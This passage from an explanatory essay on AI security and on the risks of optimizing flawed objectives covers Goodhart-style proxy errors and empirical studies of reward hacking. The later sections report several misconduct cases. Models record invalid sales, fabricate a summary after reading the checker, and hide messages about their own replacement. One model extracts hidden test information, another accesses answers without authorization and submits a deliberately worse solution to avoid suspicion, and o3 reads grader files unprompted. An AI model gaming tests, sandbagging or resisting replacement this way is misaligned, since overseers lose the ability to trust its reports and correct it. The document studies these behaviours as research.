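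Defenders who control their own code do better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, its customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers fixing their own software. AI developers also control the systems they check, and they can retrain a model without a volunteer's permission. But a neural network has no faulty line of code to correct, so each fix may take longer and may affect the model's other behavior.

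Several outsiders thought that Anthropic's figures made the program look better than it was. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that the company was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In May, Anthropic had reported that Mythos did best on two new academic tests, which the company had helped develop, of the ability to exploit flaws. That strength is awkward for a program meant to help defenders, because attackers are the ones who need to exploit flaws. A working exploit does, however, help defenders judge which flaws to fix first.

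The most persistent critic has been Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws serious, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% of the same flaws serious. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports because they did not describe security flaws. Garrity could find only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard, and even the higher count is far below the number of flaws discovered.

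Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 Anthropic-credited flaws that have public identification numbers. He takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But if defenders had reached the important flaws first, we would also expect few attacks, so the figure can't show whether he is right.

He also counts it against the program that the ledger marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. He had warned that the longer findings sat unreported, the more likely someone else was to find and fix them, and in the ledger he saw 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. But if independent searchers often find the same flaws, Rescorla's pessimism about defensive work is less justified than it was in 2005. It would also mean that attackers are probably finding some of them.

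Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that no new flaws appear during the contest, but The Hacker News notes that patches written by AI can introduce new security problems. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defense to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones arrive. Glasswing has made finding flaws much faster, but nobody has measured whether it is keeping up with the new code that AI is helping to write.

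### Weaknesses in trusted ciphers

Cryptography is a harder test for defenders because cryptographers already routinely attack their own schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two improved attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

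On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced a more serious discovery. Working independently, the two companies had come across mathematical flaws in certain ciphers and related methods that keep internet traffic secure, in both cases during tests of models they had not yet released. Since the flaws belong to the mathematics itself, they had been there all along. This supports the premise that a strong search finds possibilities people never considered, even in a field where experts look for weaknesses professionally.

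The defenders also did much of what an optimist would hope for. The companies told the US government before the public, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods. They moved up their own systems' switch to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, from several years away to the first half of 2027. These algorithms rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

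Governments had already begun to respond. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and called the discovery a big deal. British officials confirmed that it concerned cryptography now in use but saw "no immediate threat", and Britain's NCSC urged organizations to act on the migration. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes a separate US statement that also denied an "immediate and widespread threat".

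The defenders were partly lucky. Cryptographers had developed the replacement methods because they feared quantum computers, and the methods happened to protect against a danger the cryptographers had not foreseen. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organizations should be able to change algorithms quickly rather than rely on any one. This preparation doesn't require anyone to list the flaws in advance, so it is one of the better answers to the problem of the missing items.

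However, a replacement cannot protect messages that have already been stolen. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they have the means. The joint statement also acknowledges that others besides American laboratories are doing this research. An attacker who had found the same weaknesses would have kept quiet, so the public record will show more of the defenders' successes than of the attackers'.

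In this case the models searched because researchers asked them to, and the researchers learned the results, so a very strong search helped the defenders. If a model had searched for weaknesses for its own reasons, the same ability would have helped the attacker. Defenders who rely on AI tools therefore first have to make sure that the tools report what they find, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

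### Checking a system before release

Defenders of AI systems also have to check the systems themselves. In early September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It still planned to release the model broadly but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

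Here a developer recognized a dangerous ability before the public had access to it, and held back part of the model while hoping to sell shares to investors. That is good evidence that a company can spot some dangers in advance and will sometimes act on them, but much weaker evidence that developers would notice a model's bad tendencies. A model can show an ability whenever testers ask for it, but a tendency may appear only in situations they never tried, and nobody hears about the flaws that tests miss until something goes wrong.

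Developers can also retrain a model that fails its tests, but the version that eventually passes may still be defective. Suppose half the versions a company trains have a hidden defect. Its tests catch 90% of the defective versions and pass all the sound ones, and the company keeps training new versions until one passes. That version has about a 9% chance of being defective. If nine in ten versions are defective to begin with, the chance is about 47%. Repeated testing selects for versions that pass the tests, which is only a proxy for being sound, and how well this works depends on how often training produces defects. Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle implies that developers should try to lower that rate before they rely on tests to filter out defective versions.

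Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but checking becomes harder when the system knows more than its checkers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post on the July attacks, explains that anyone can verify the attack on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and checking that it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speedup and harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of such a result, but it often still takes a human expert to confirm that the theorem as written means what people think it means. An AI system's claim that its plan for a power grid is safe may be more like the AES result, and there may be no theorem to write down.

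Even skilled checkers can't find some flaws before release. If the delivery company had tested its route program in January, the lake road would have passed, because the ice was thick. In April, fixing the route would depend on the first driver to see water. Software companies fix many of their flaws after release, and they usually survive them.

AI developers can make such first accidents smaller by releasing a system in stages, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's hacking abilities. But defenders have to act quickly on what they see. OpenAI has conceded it could have reacted sooner to prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Staged release also doesn't help with flaws that appear only when a system is in wide use, such as thousands of copies making the same mistake on the same day.

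## How wrong must an objective be before optimizing it does harm?

No AI system's objective will exactly match what people want, so anyone who checks a system needs to know which mismatches are tolerable. That depends less on the average size of the errors than on where they fall. Even a very strong search does little damage if the proxy is slightly wrong about every option, but it can be disastrous if the proxy is exactly right about almost all of them, because the search may pick one of the few that the proxy badly overrates.

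### Errors everywhere and errors somewhere

Suppose the delivery company cares only about speed, and its program's estimate of a route's duration is never more than 3 minutes off on any route. Write V for an option's true value, U for its score, and ε for the largest possible gap between the two. If *a* is the option that is truly best and *b* is the one with the highest score, then

V(b) ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ V(a) − 2ε

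The middle step holds because no option scores higher than *b*, and the other two steps follow from the limit on the error. The program's choice is therefore at most 2ε, or 6 minutes, slower than the best route. This bound is the same whether the program compares ten routes or a trillion.

A small average error gives no such protection. In the thousand-option example, if the five worthless options score 1 and the other scores are correct, the average error is only 0.005, yet a strong optimizer picks an option worth 0 when it could have had one worth almost 1. In general, an average error of δ over *n* options means a total error of *n*δ, all of which may fall on the option the optimizer picks. The same average error can therefore allow more harm when there are more options.

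Random testing measures average accuracy. If testers check 3,000 options at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one option in 1,000 is wrong. If the system can choose among a million options, nearly 1,000 of them could still be wrong.

### One wrong state

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked how strict a test of an AI system's values must be to exclude every disastrous system. In their model, researchers train an agent, check that its values agree closely enough with people's, and then let it optimize the world.

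In this model, an optimizer is a process that starts with a probability for each state of the world and shifts probability toward states that score highly on some target. Its power is *k*, and at zero power it changes nothing. As *k* increases, the expected score never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability lies on states that score close to the maximum. For example, an optimizer could multiply each state's starting probability by e^(k × score) and rescale the results to add up to one. The agent's values are *catastrophic* if every optimizer that pursues them, from any starting point, eventually brings the expected value for people down to that of the worst state.

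In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight on. A turn slows a train down, and if both turn, they crash. The agent agrees with people about three of the four outcomes but gives the crash a perfect score. The last three columns below show the result of applying the multiplying process to the agent's values, starting from equal probabilities.

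| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent | Chance at k = 0 | Chance at k = 10 | Chance at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | practically 0 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 | 25% | 70% | 99.3% |

The expected value for people falls from 0.50 to 0.26 and then to less than 0.01. If the agent had scored the crash at 0.89, the process would eventually have settled on sending both trains straight. A huge error is harmless in the limit if it leaves the bad option scored just below the best one.

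Suppose the researchers' test accepts any agent that disagrees with people about at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect and are not indifferent among them all, a catastrophic agent can pass whenever β is at least one divided by the number of states, so a test that tolerates even one wrong state is too lax. Giving the top score to the state people like least produces such an agent. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, so the test would have to reject an agent that disagrees with people about only one of them.

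People who would be happy with many outcomes are harder to harm this way. If they consider 100 of 1,000 states perfect and don't consider all the others equally bad, a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about at least 101 states. It must overrate the worst state and underrate every perfect one, because otherwise some optimizers would choose a perfect state. The definition is strict enough to exclude an agent that ranks the crash equal to the perfect states, even though that agent might still choose the crash.

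In a second version of the model, states vary continuously and the test allows small disagreements everywhere. A catastrophic agent can pass however strict the test is, because its values can spike at the worst state, and the spike can be so thin that random checks almost never land on it. In a third version, the agent wants more of everything people want more of, but trades these things off differently. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant whose AI manager cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One such manager would give up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. An agent like this wastes nothing, because it always ends in a state where getting more of one thing means having less of another. How badly people can fare depends on the worst of those states.

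Cross and colleagues concede that they have shown that catastrophic agents can pass such tests, but not that this is likely. They call the agent with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural agents that pass a strong test would be good for people. Estimating the odds would require knowing how often training produces each set of values. Training seems to favor simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

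The railway example roughly illustrates the difference. Suppose the agent gives a perfect score to a state chosen at random, instead of to the crash in particular. The outcome would be worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. Setting the switches at random would give the same average. A random error of this kind therefore removes the benefit of optimization but doesn't, on average, produce the worst result.

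### Thin and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied random errors in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. They model each score as the answer's true value plus an error.

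Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 1,000 options scores about 4.6. On average, half of that is true value, or about 2.3. Choosing by true value directly would have yielded about 3.24. A proxy that is half noise therefore loses about 30% of the possible gain, but searching more options still increases the expected true value.

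Errors behave differently when they have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. For example, suppose errors exceed *x* with probability 1/x³ for every *x* above 1. Their standard deviation is 0.87, slightly less than that of the bell-shaped errors, but their extremes are far larger. The largest of 1,000 errors is typically about 10, and the largest of a million is about 100. The table gives the approximate true value of the option an optimizer picks, in standard deviations above an average option.

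| How the optimizer picks | With bell-shaped errors | With heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| At random from the top-scoring tenth | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| The best of a million | 3.4 | 0.04 |

If value and error both follow bell curves, an option that scores 4.6 most likely has a value of 2.3 and an error of 2.3. An average option with an error of 4.6 is about 200 times rarer. If the error has heavy tails instead, an option that scores 100 almost certainly owes its score to error alone. An option with a value of 2 would need an error of only 98, but errors of 98 are only about 6% more common than errors of 100, which doesn't make up for how rare a value of 2 is.

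Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in a score is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the options that pass a score threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the selected options end up no worse on average than an option chosen at random.

They also tested two real reward models. The scores for 16,000 answers from a small chatbot roughly followed a bell curve, but the result for 30,000 random strings of text was less clear for one of the models. They then used a method for attacking chatbots to search for strings with extreme scores, and found only modest ones. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the search can't rule out extreme scores. They also measured scores rather than errors, although heavy-tailed errors would normally produce heavy-tailed scores.

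Independence is the weaker assumption. In one of their examples, options of ordinary value, within one standard deviation of average, have noisy scores, and all others have exact ones. The errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of value. Yet the highest scores go to ordinary options with lucky noise, so the value of the winners never rises beyond about 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but among the noisy options the search still favors the better ones.)

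Optimizing a flawed score gives a worse-than-average result only if the score's errors favor bad options. If value and error both follow bell curves, this happens only when the correlation between them is negative and stronger than the ratio of value's standard deviation to the error's. For example, if the error's standard deviation is twice the value's and the correlation is −0.7, the best-scoring of 1,000 options is about 0.9 standard deviations worse than average. But the designers would have a good chance of noticing this, because even the better-scoring of two options would on average be worse than the other. A proxy is more dangerous when it works among ordinary options and misleads only at the extremes. Competition for resources, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, can produce such a proxy, and so can a few large errors that testing is unlikely to find.

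### What an average option is like

How dangerous an average result is depends on which options the average is taken over. For a chatbot, an average result is an ordinary answer from the model before RLHF, which is seldom dangerous. For a system that could rearrange most of the matter on Earth, an option picked at random from everything it could do would leave nothing alive.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs an argument that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky holds that a future shaped by values that lack even one important part of human values could be worthless. For example, a civilization that never got bored might replay its single best experience forever. The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen concerns extreme optimization. A slightly wrong objective may agree well with the true one among familiar options, but an extreme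 optimizer searches a much larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it does, a maximal score is no evidence of value, and we should expect the chosen option to be worth about as much as a random point in that space, which is close to nothing.

Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, since it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down. He also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are particular kinds of slight difference. Removing boredom altogether is a bigger change than giving it a little less weight. In the factory example, too, leaving out maintenance and clean-up did much more harm than tripling the weight on output.

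He adds that the argument seems to apply to people as well. Someone who wants to maximize happiness and someone who wants only to minimize suffering agree about almost everything in ordinary life. With unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. If every small difference in values is disastrous under extreme optimization, hardly anyone could trust anyone else with the future. Carlsmith thinks that many people would do much better with it than a system that wanted only paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are survivable, and the question is whether those between an AI system and people would be.

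*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of average. A humanoid robot that acts at random falls over and lies on the floor. It does no good but hardly any harm, so people keep roughly what they already have. An extremely capable robot pursuing an arbitrary objective would do everything it could to produce outcomes that score well on that objective, and those may look nothing like the present world. Neither robot has any information about what people want, but only the capable one is dangerous. The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome whose value falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two levels.

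They give the example of an AI agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes its tests, and the grid becomes prone to a disastrous blackout. An agent that typed code at random would be unlikely to cause this harm, because it could hardly get a change accepted.

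### How much a safe objective has to contain

Designers could try to describe what they want in more detail. Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum for how much detail they would need if they have to fix the objective before the agent learns about its surroundings, and if the objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In words, the information the objective must contain is at least the number of contingencies it has to cover multiplied by the information needed for each. In symbols,

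I ≥ (1/p) × D(T ‖ A + s/2)

Here I is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about people's true preferences. The probability that a fully capable agent could bring about a particular outcome is at most *p*. T is the safety threshold, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome. A and *s* are the average and the standard deviation of the value people get when the agent pursues the best objective anyone could write without knowing what people want. D is a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

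D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y))

It grows without limit as *y* approaches zero, which is the case where almost every arbitrary objective leads to ruin.

Suppose a man with severe allergies ranks the dishes in an endless cookbook, and a waiter will bring him the highest-ranked dish the kitchen can make. Only one dish in 1,000 is safe for him. The kitchen has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to make any given dish, and he doesn't know which ones it can make. He wants at least an even chance of a safe meal. In this simple case a dish is either safe or not, so *s* drops out, and D(0.5 ‖ 0.001) is about 4 bits. The ranking must therefore contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, of information about his allergies. Most of that information is about dishes further down the ranking, which he needs because the kitchen almost certainly can't make his first few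 choices.

The calculation assumes that the safety of one dish is independent of the safety of another. This is false if the man is allergic to nuts, and he can then rule out many unsafe dishes by writing "no nuts". Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the values of different outcomes are independent is a limitation. They prove a second version in which outcomes come in groups, with the same value within each group and independent values across groups. The bound keeps the same form, with *p* now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that grouping similar outcomes may not make *p* much larger, because such outcomes tend to be achievable in the same circumstances.

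For the software agent, they suggest that identifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, because an outcome is the entire future record of what happens to the software. Millions or billions of contingencies would then make the total impossible to supply. But that estimate treats the groups as unrelated, while human preferences involve general concepts, such as injury or consent, that apply to cases nobody has seen. Pope would add that a language model has already learned many of those concepts from human text. The bound counts everything developers pass on about people's preferences as part of the message, so pretraining already provides a very long message. The result is therefore a strong argument against an objective that has to list the good outcomes, but a much weaker one against an objective that captures why they are good.

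Designers don't need to cover every contingency in advance if the agent can ask people about outcomes it is unsure of, or if they can correct the objective as they watch the agent work. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on these approaches, and on systems that learn during training and then stay fixed, as most AI systems do today. Such systems don't explicitly optimize an objective while people use them, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems would behave as if they did.

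### Limiting the pressure

The other remedy is to optimize less. Marklund and colleagues model a system that weighs its proxy score against how far it departs from a harmless default way of acting. They prove that even if the designers can convey only a tiny amount of information about what they want, some proxy and level of optimization pressure will lead to a better result than the default. The only condition is that some defaults, though they all look equally good in advance, sometimes turn out better than others. Under what the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, the system achieves nothing with too little pressure and causes a catastrophe with too much.

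The theorem doesn't specify how much optimization pressure is right. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karwowski and colleagues, proposes a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the point where further optimizing the proxy does harm. Any such rule needs some information about how wrong the proxy may be, because optimizing the exact opposite of true value would do harm from the first step. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can identify that point in advance for general-purpose AI and calls for a principled limit on how far developers optimize it.

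Maier and colleagues also consider it plausible that, by default, strong optimization makes the proxy and true value move in opposite directions. Random errors don't have that effect, as the heavy-tailed case shows, so this claim needs an argument that the errors favor bad options. They also argue that trained systems never fully satisfy their objective, because data, computing power and network size are limited. They take this as a further source of mismatch, but it also means that a system optimizes its objective less strongly than a perfect optimizer would.

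Developers already limit the pressure in RLHF by penalizing a language model for moving away from its original version. They usually measure the distance by *KL divergence*, the average number of bits of evidence that an output from the new version gives that it came from that version rather than the original. This works when errors have thin tails. For example, if value and error follow the bell curves above, raising the average score by 7.5 points takes about 20 bits of divergence, and half the rise is true value.

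Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence. In the example where a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, about one output in a million scores above 100. A model that produces such outputs 5% of the time raises its average score by about 7.5, with a KL divergence of 0.7 bits. Producing outputs that score above 10,000 once in 2,000 times gives the same increase with only about 0.01 bits. Because these outputs are so rare, the KL penalty is tiny and true value hardly changes.

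Bounding the scores would prevent this, but it creates another error when the real stakes are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with a bounded reward, which would be penalized no more for an enormous loss than for a large one.

*Quantilizers* are another way of limiting pressure. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, which came from its researcher Jessica Taylor, and gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead takes plans from a trusted source, such as what human traders do, ranks them by expected winnings, and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*.

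A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted source's plans makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under that source. If human traders cause a crash once in a million plans, a quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth causes one at most once in 100,000. The heavy-tailed trick works because KL divergence limits the increase only on average. The model that scored above 100 for 5% of its outputs made those outputs 50,000 times more common, which a quantilizer could do only if *q* were 1/50,000 or smaller.

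In the thousand-option example, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth chooses one of the five worthless options 5% of the time, and its average result is worth about 0.9. That is far better than either a random pick or the best of 1,000. If it picks from the top hundredth, half of its choices are worthless.

A quantilizer performs worse than a full optimizer when the proxy is good. With bell-shaped errors, choosing from the top tenth gives a value of 1.2, while choosing the best of a million gives 3.4. On Yudkowsky's scale, choosing from the top tenth is only about 3.3 bits of optimization, no matter how much computing power the developer buys. A quantilizer based on human plans will also rarely propose a cure that no human would have thought of, and finding such cures is a large part of why people want powerful AI.

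The guarantee also applies to each choice separately, so a system that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 5% risk, has a 99.4% chance of choosing a worthless option at least once. That matters far more if a worthless option causes a crash than if it wastes an afternoon. The trusted source must also be reliable, because a quantilizer can make the source's mistakes up to 1/q times as common.

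### Disappointment and catastrophe

Neth distinguishes two kinds of loss from optimizing a proxy. The *ideal loss* is how far the result falls short of the best possible one, and the *actual loss* is how far it falls short of the present situation. The factory that maximizes only output suffers both. But if it starts with idle workers, it suffers only an ideal loss, so the outcome is disappointing but no worse than the present situation.

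The 2ε bound limits the ideal loss, and it rules out an actual loss whenever the present is more than 2ε worse than the best possible outcome. When errors are thin-tailed and independent of true value, strong optimization still produces something better than an average option, so people lose only part of the possible gain.

Heavy-tailed errors in an objective wipe out the gain from optimizing it, so whether optimization does harm depends on how an average option compares with the present. For a chatbot that answers questions, an average option is a bad answer, but for a system that can redesign a power grid or take control of large amounts of land and materials, it may be a catastrophe even though no error favors harm. Errors that do favor harm, through competition for resources or a very high score for a terrible state, are worse and can cause a loss even when an average option would be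 fine.

The same flaw in an objective can be disappointing in one system and catastrophic in a more capable one. As capability grows, the system searches a wider range of options, which include more of the proxy's errors, until most of the options are worse than the present situation. Developers can't assume that an objective that failed tolerably in the past will do so again.

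## Do trained AI systems seek out unforeseen loopholes?

A delivery program that sends vans across thin ice was built to optimize. Only observation can show whether trained language models behave like optimizers too. An observed failure fully supports the argument if the designers overlooked the loophole, the system found it by looking for a better score, and the behavior becomes more common with more ability or training. Few cases meet all three conditions. Researchers who leave a loophole open to see which models use it have already foreseen it. Accidents involve loopholes that nobody foresaw, but they have no comparison group, and people report only the ones they notice.

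### Early surprises

Programs were finding loopholes long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects dozens of cases from researchers who simulate natural selection on computers. In one case, researchers who wanted creatures that could walk scored them by how fast they moved. Evolution produced tall, stiff creatures that covered ground quickly by falling over. The researchers had not foreseen this, and the program found it without looking for it, by making random changes and keeping those that scored well. Because the anthology collects surprises, it can't show how often evolution did what people wanted.

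In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They deliberately gave simulated agents flawed rewards and varied the agents' ability. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In some tasks the change came suddenly once the agents passed a certain level of ability.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied language models in the same year. Having people rate a huge number of answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment and optimized answers to score well with smaller models trained to imitate it. As optimization continued, the large model's scores rose, leveled off and then fell, much as true value does in the factory example. In both studies, the researchers knew the reward was flawed but not exactly how the agents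 would exploit it.

### Loopholes that researchers leave open

Unlike these early agents, language models can read their instructions and reason about the scoring. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests whether models use this ability for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. It uses eight settings, each with a loophole. In one, the model acts as a sales assistant that is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In another, the model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the checking program only looks for an answer in the right format.

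A third setting tests whether an email assistant protects itself. A colleague writes to the user recommending a better email assistant, and the model decides whether the user should read the message. The researchers compared how often the model hid that message with how often it hid a similar one about replacing the user's Slack assistant.

Every leading model tested exploited the loophole at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Two of the eight measures are differences between conditions, with negative values counted as zero, so chance alone would produce a small positive rate on those two, though not the differences between models.

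Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models to see what training contributes. The second model in each pair was made from the first through *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well, here mostly on mathematics and programming problems. The second model exploited loopholes more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. For example, a rate of 10% would rise to between about 13% and 27%. The increase averaged 301% in the programming settings but only 43% in the others, so much of the habit may be limited to tasks like those used in training.

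Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since the earlier models often couldn't get far enough to cheat in the more complicated settings. A company comparing a less capable system with a more capable one could mistake the first system's inability to cheat for good character.

Giving models more time to reason increased loophole exploitation only weakly, whereas a large increase would be expected if models exploited loopholes because they reasoned their way to them. All six models tested this way exploited loopholes more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led it to exploit loopholes less. The two Claude models exploited loopholes as much or more when they did not reason at all. RL training therefore had a clearer effect than how long the models reasoned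 at the time of use.

These loopholes were foreseen, and the models barely had to look for them. In two multiple-choice settings, the prompt identified the high-scoring bad option. The task with the empty file required a little more initiative. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the program that would check its work, and made up a summary of a nonexistent article.

Telling the models not to use the specific loophole reduced cheating for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already rarely cheated. It nearly eliminated cheating in the sales setting but had much less effect on programming tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers usually wouldn't know which exploits to forbid. Letting the model skip a task it could not complete helps even with loopholes nobody has thought of, because it gives the model an honest alternative whatever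 the loophole is. This option cut fabricated answers in the empty-file setting to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%, but it helped less in the programming settings.

Other models have gone out of their way to reach information their evaluators meant to keep from them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests, and its cheating rate was the highest METR had detected for any public model in that test setup. Anthropic documented a case in which Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al.,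 2026) cites both cases as signs that models already target the process that scores them.

### Pleasing the grader

In Turner's story of two schoolboys, one cares about working hard and the other about his mother's rating of his work. The boys behave alike until working hard and getting a good rating require different behavior. Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate these two motives in a language model.

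They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, describing a world in which the automated grader that scores the model prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared the code. If the model follows only leadership's preferences, the first copy should use double quotation marks and the second should use single ones. If it follows the grader, the results should be reversed.

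Training on documents has an advantage over stating the preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize such a prompt as a test and do whatever it expects the testers to want. The conflict between the two authorities also matters, because a model that learned only of the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users shared it.

The researchers first tested the method on three versions of an open model that they had trained to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most cases, though the version trained to please users sometimes still appeared to favor the grader.

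They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from four stages of a training run. The run aimed only at ability and included no safety training, so none of these versions was the product that OpenAI released. The tendency to follow the grader grew over the run, clearly on two of the four main sets of programming tasks and with mixed results on the other two. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

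Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then found it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

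| Stage of training | If the grader rewards finishing | If the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning from them that the grader rewards finishing. So even without the documents, it behaved much like a model that expects a grader to reward only results. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the early version. Training had made its honesty depend on the grader, which is safe only as long as the grader rewards honesty and the model expects to be graded.

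A similar result appeared in two open models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On short programming tasks, one model's average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and the other's rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues infer that at least part of what the models learned was a broad tendency to satisfy graders.

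This is the strongest evidence so far against Pope's view that training on an objective almost never produces a system that wants that objective. It doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, because the method can't distinguish that from following the grader as a means to something else. The evidence on how tendencies change during training comes from one run of one family of models, on short programming tasks. The models in the promise experiment didn't discover the conflict themselves, because the researchers had taught it to them. But some versions of o3 searched for the grader's files and read them without being asked, in up to a third of trials on tests designed to reveal this tendency.

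### How a habit spreads

Training rewards outputs, and a trait that tends to accompany successful outputs can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if training keeps outputs in proportion to how well they do,

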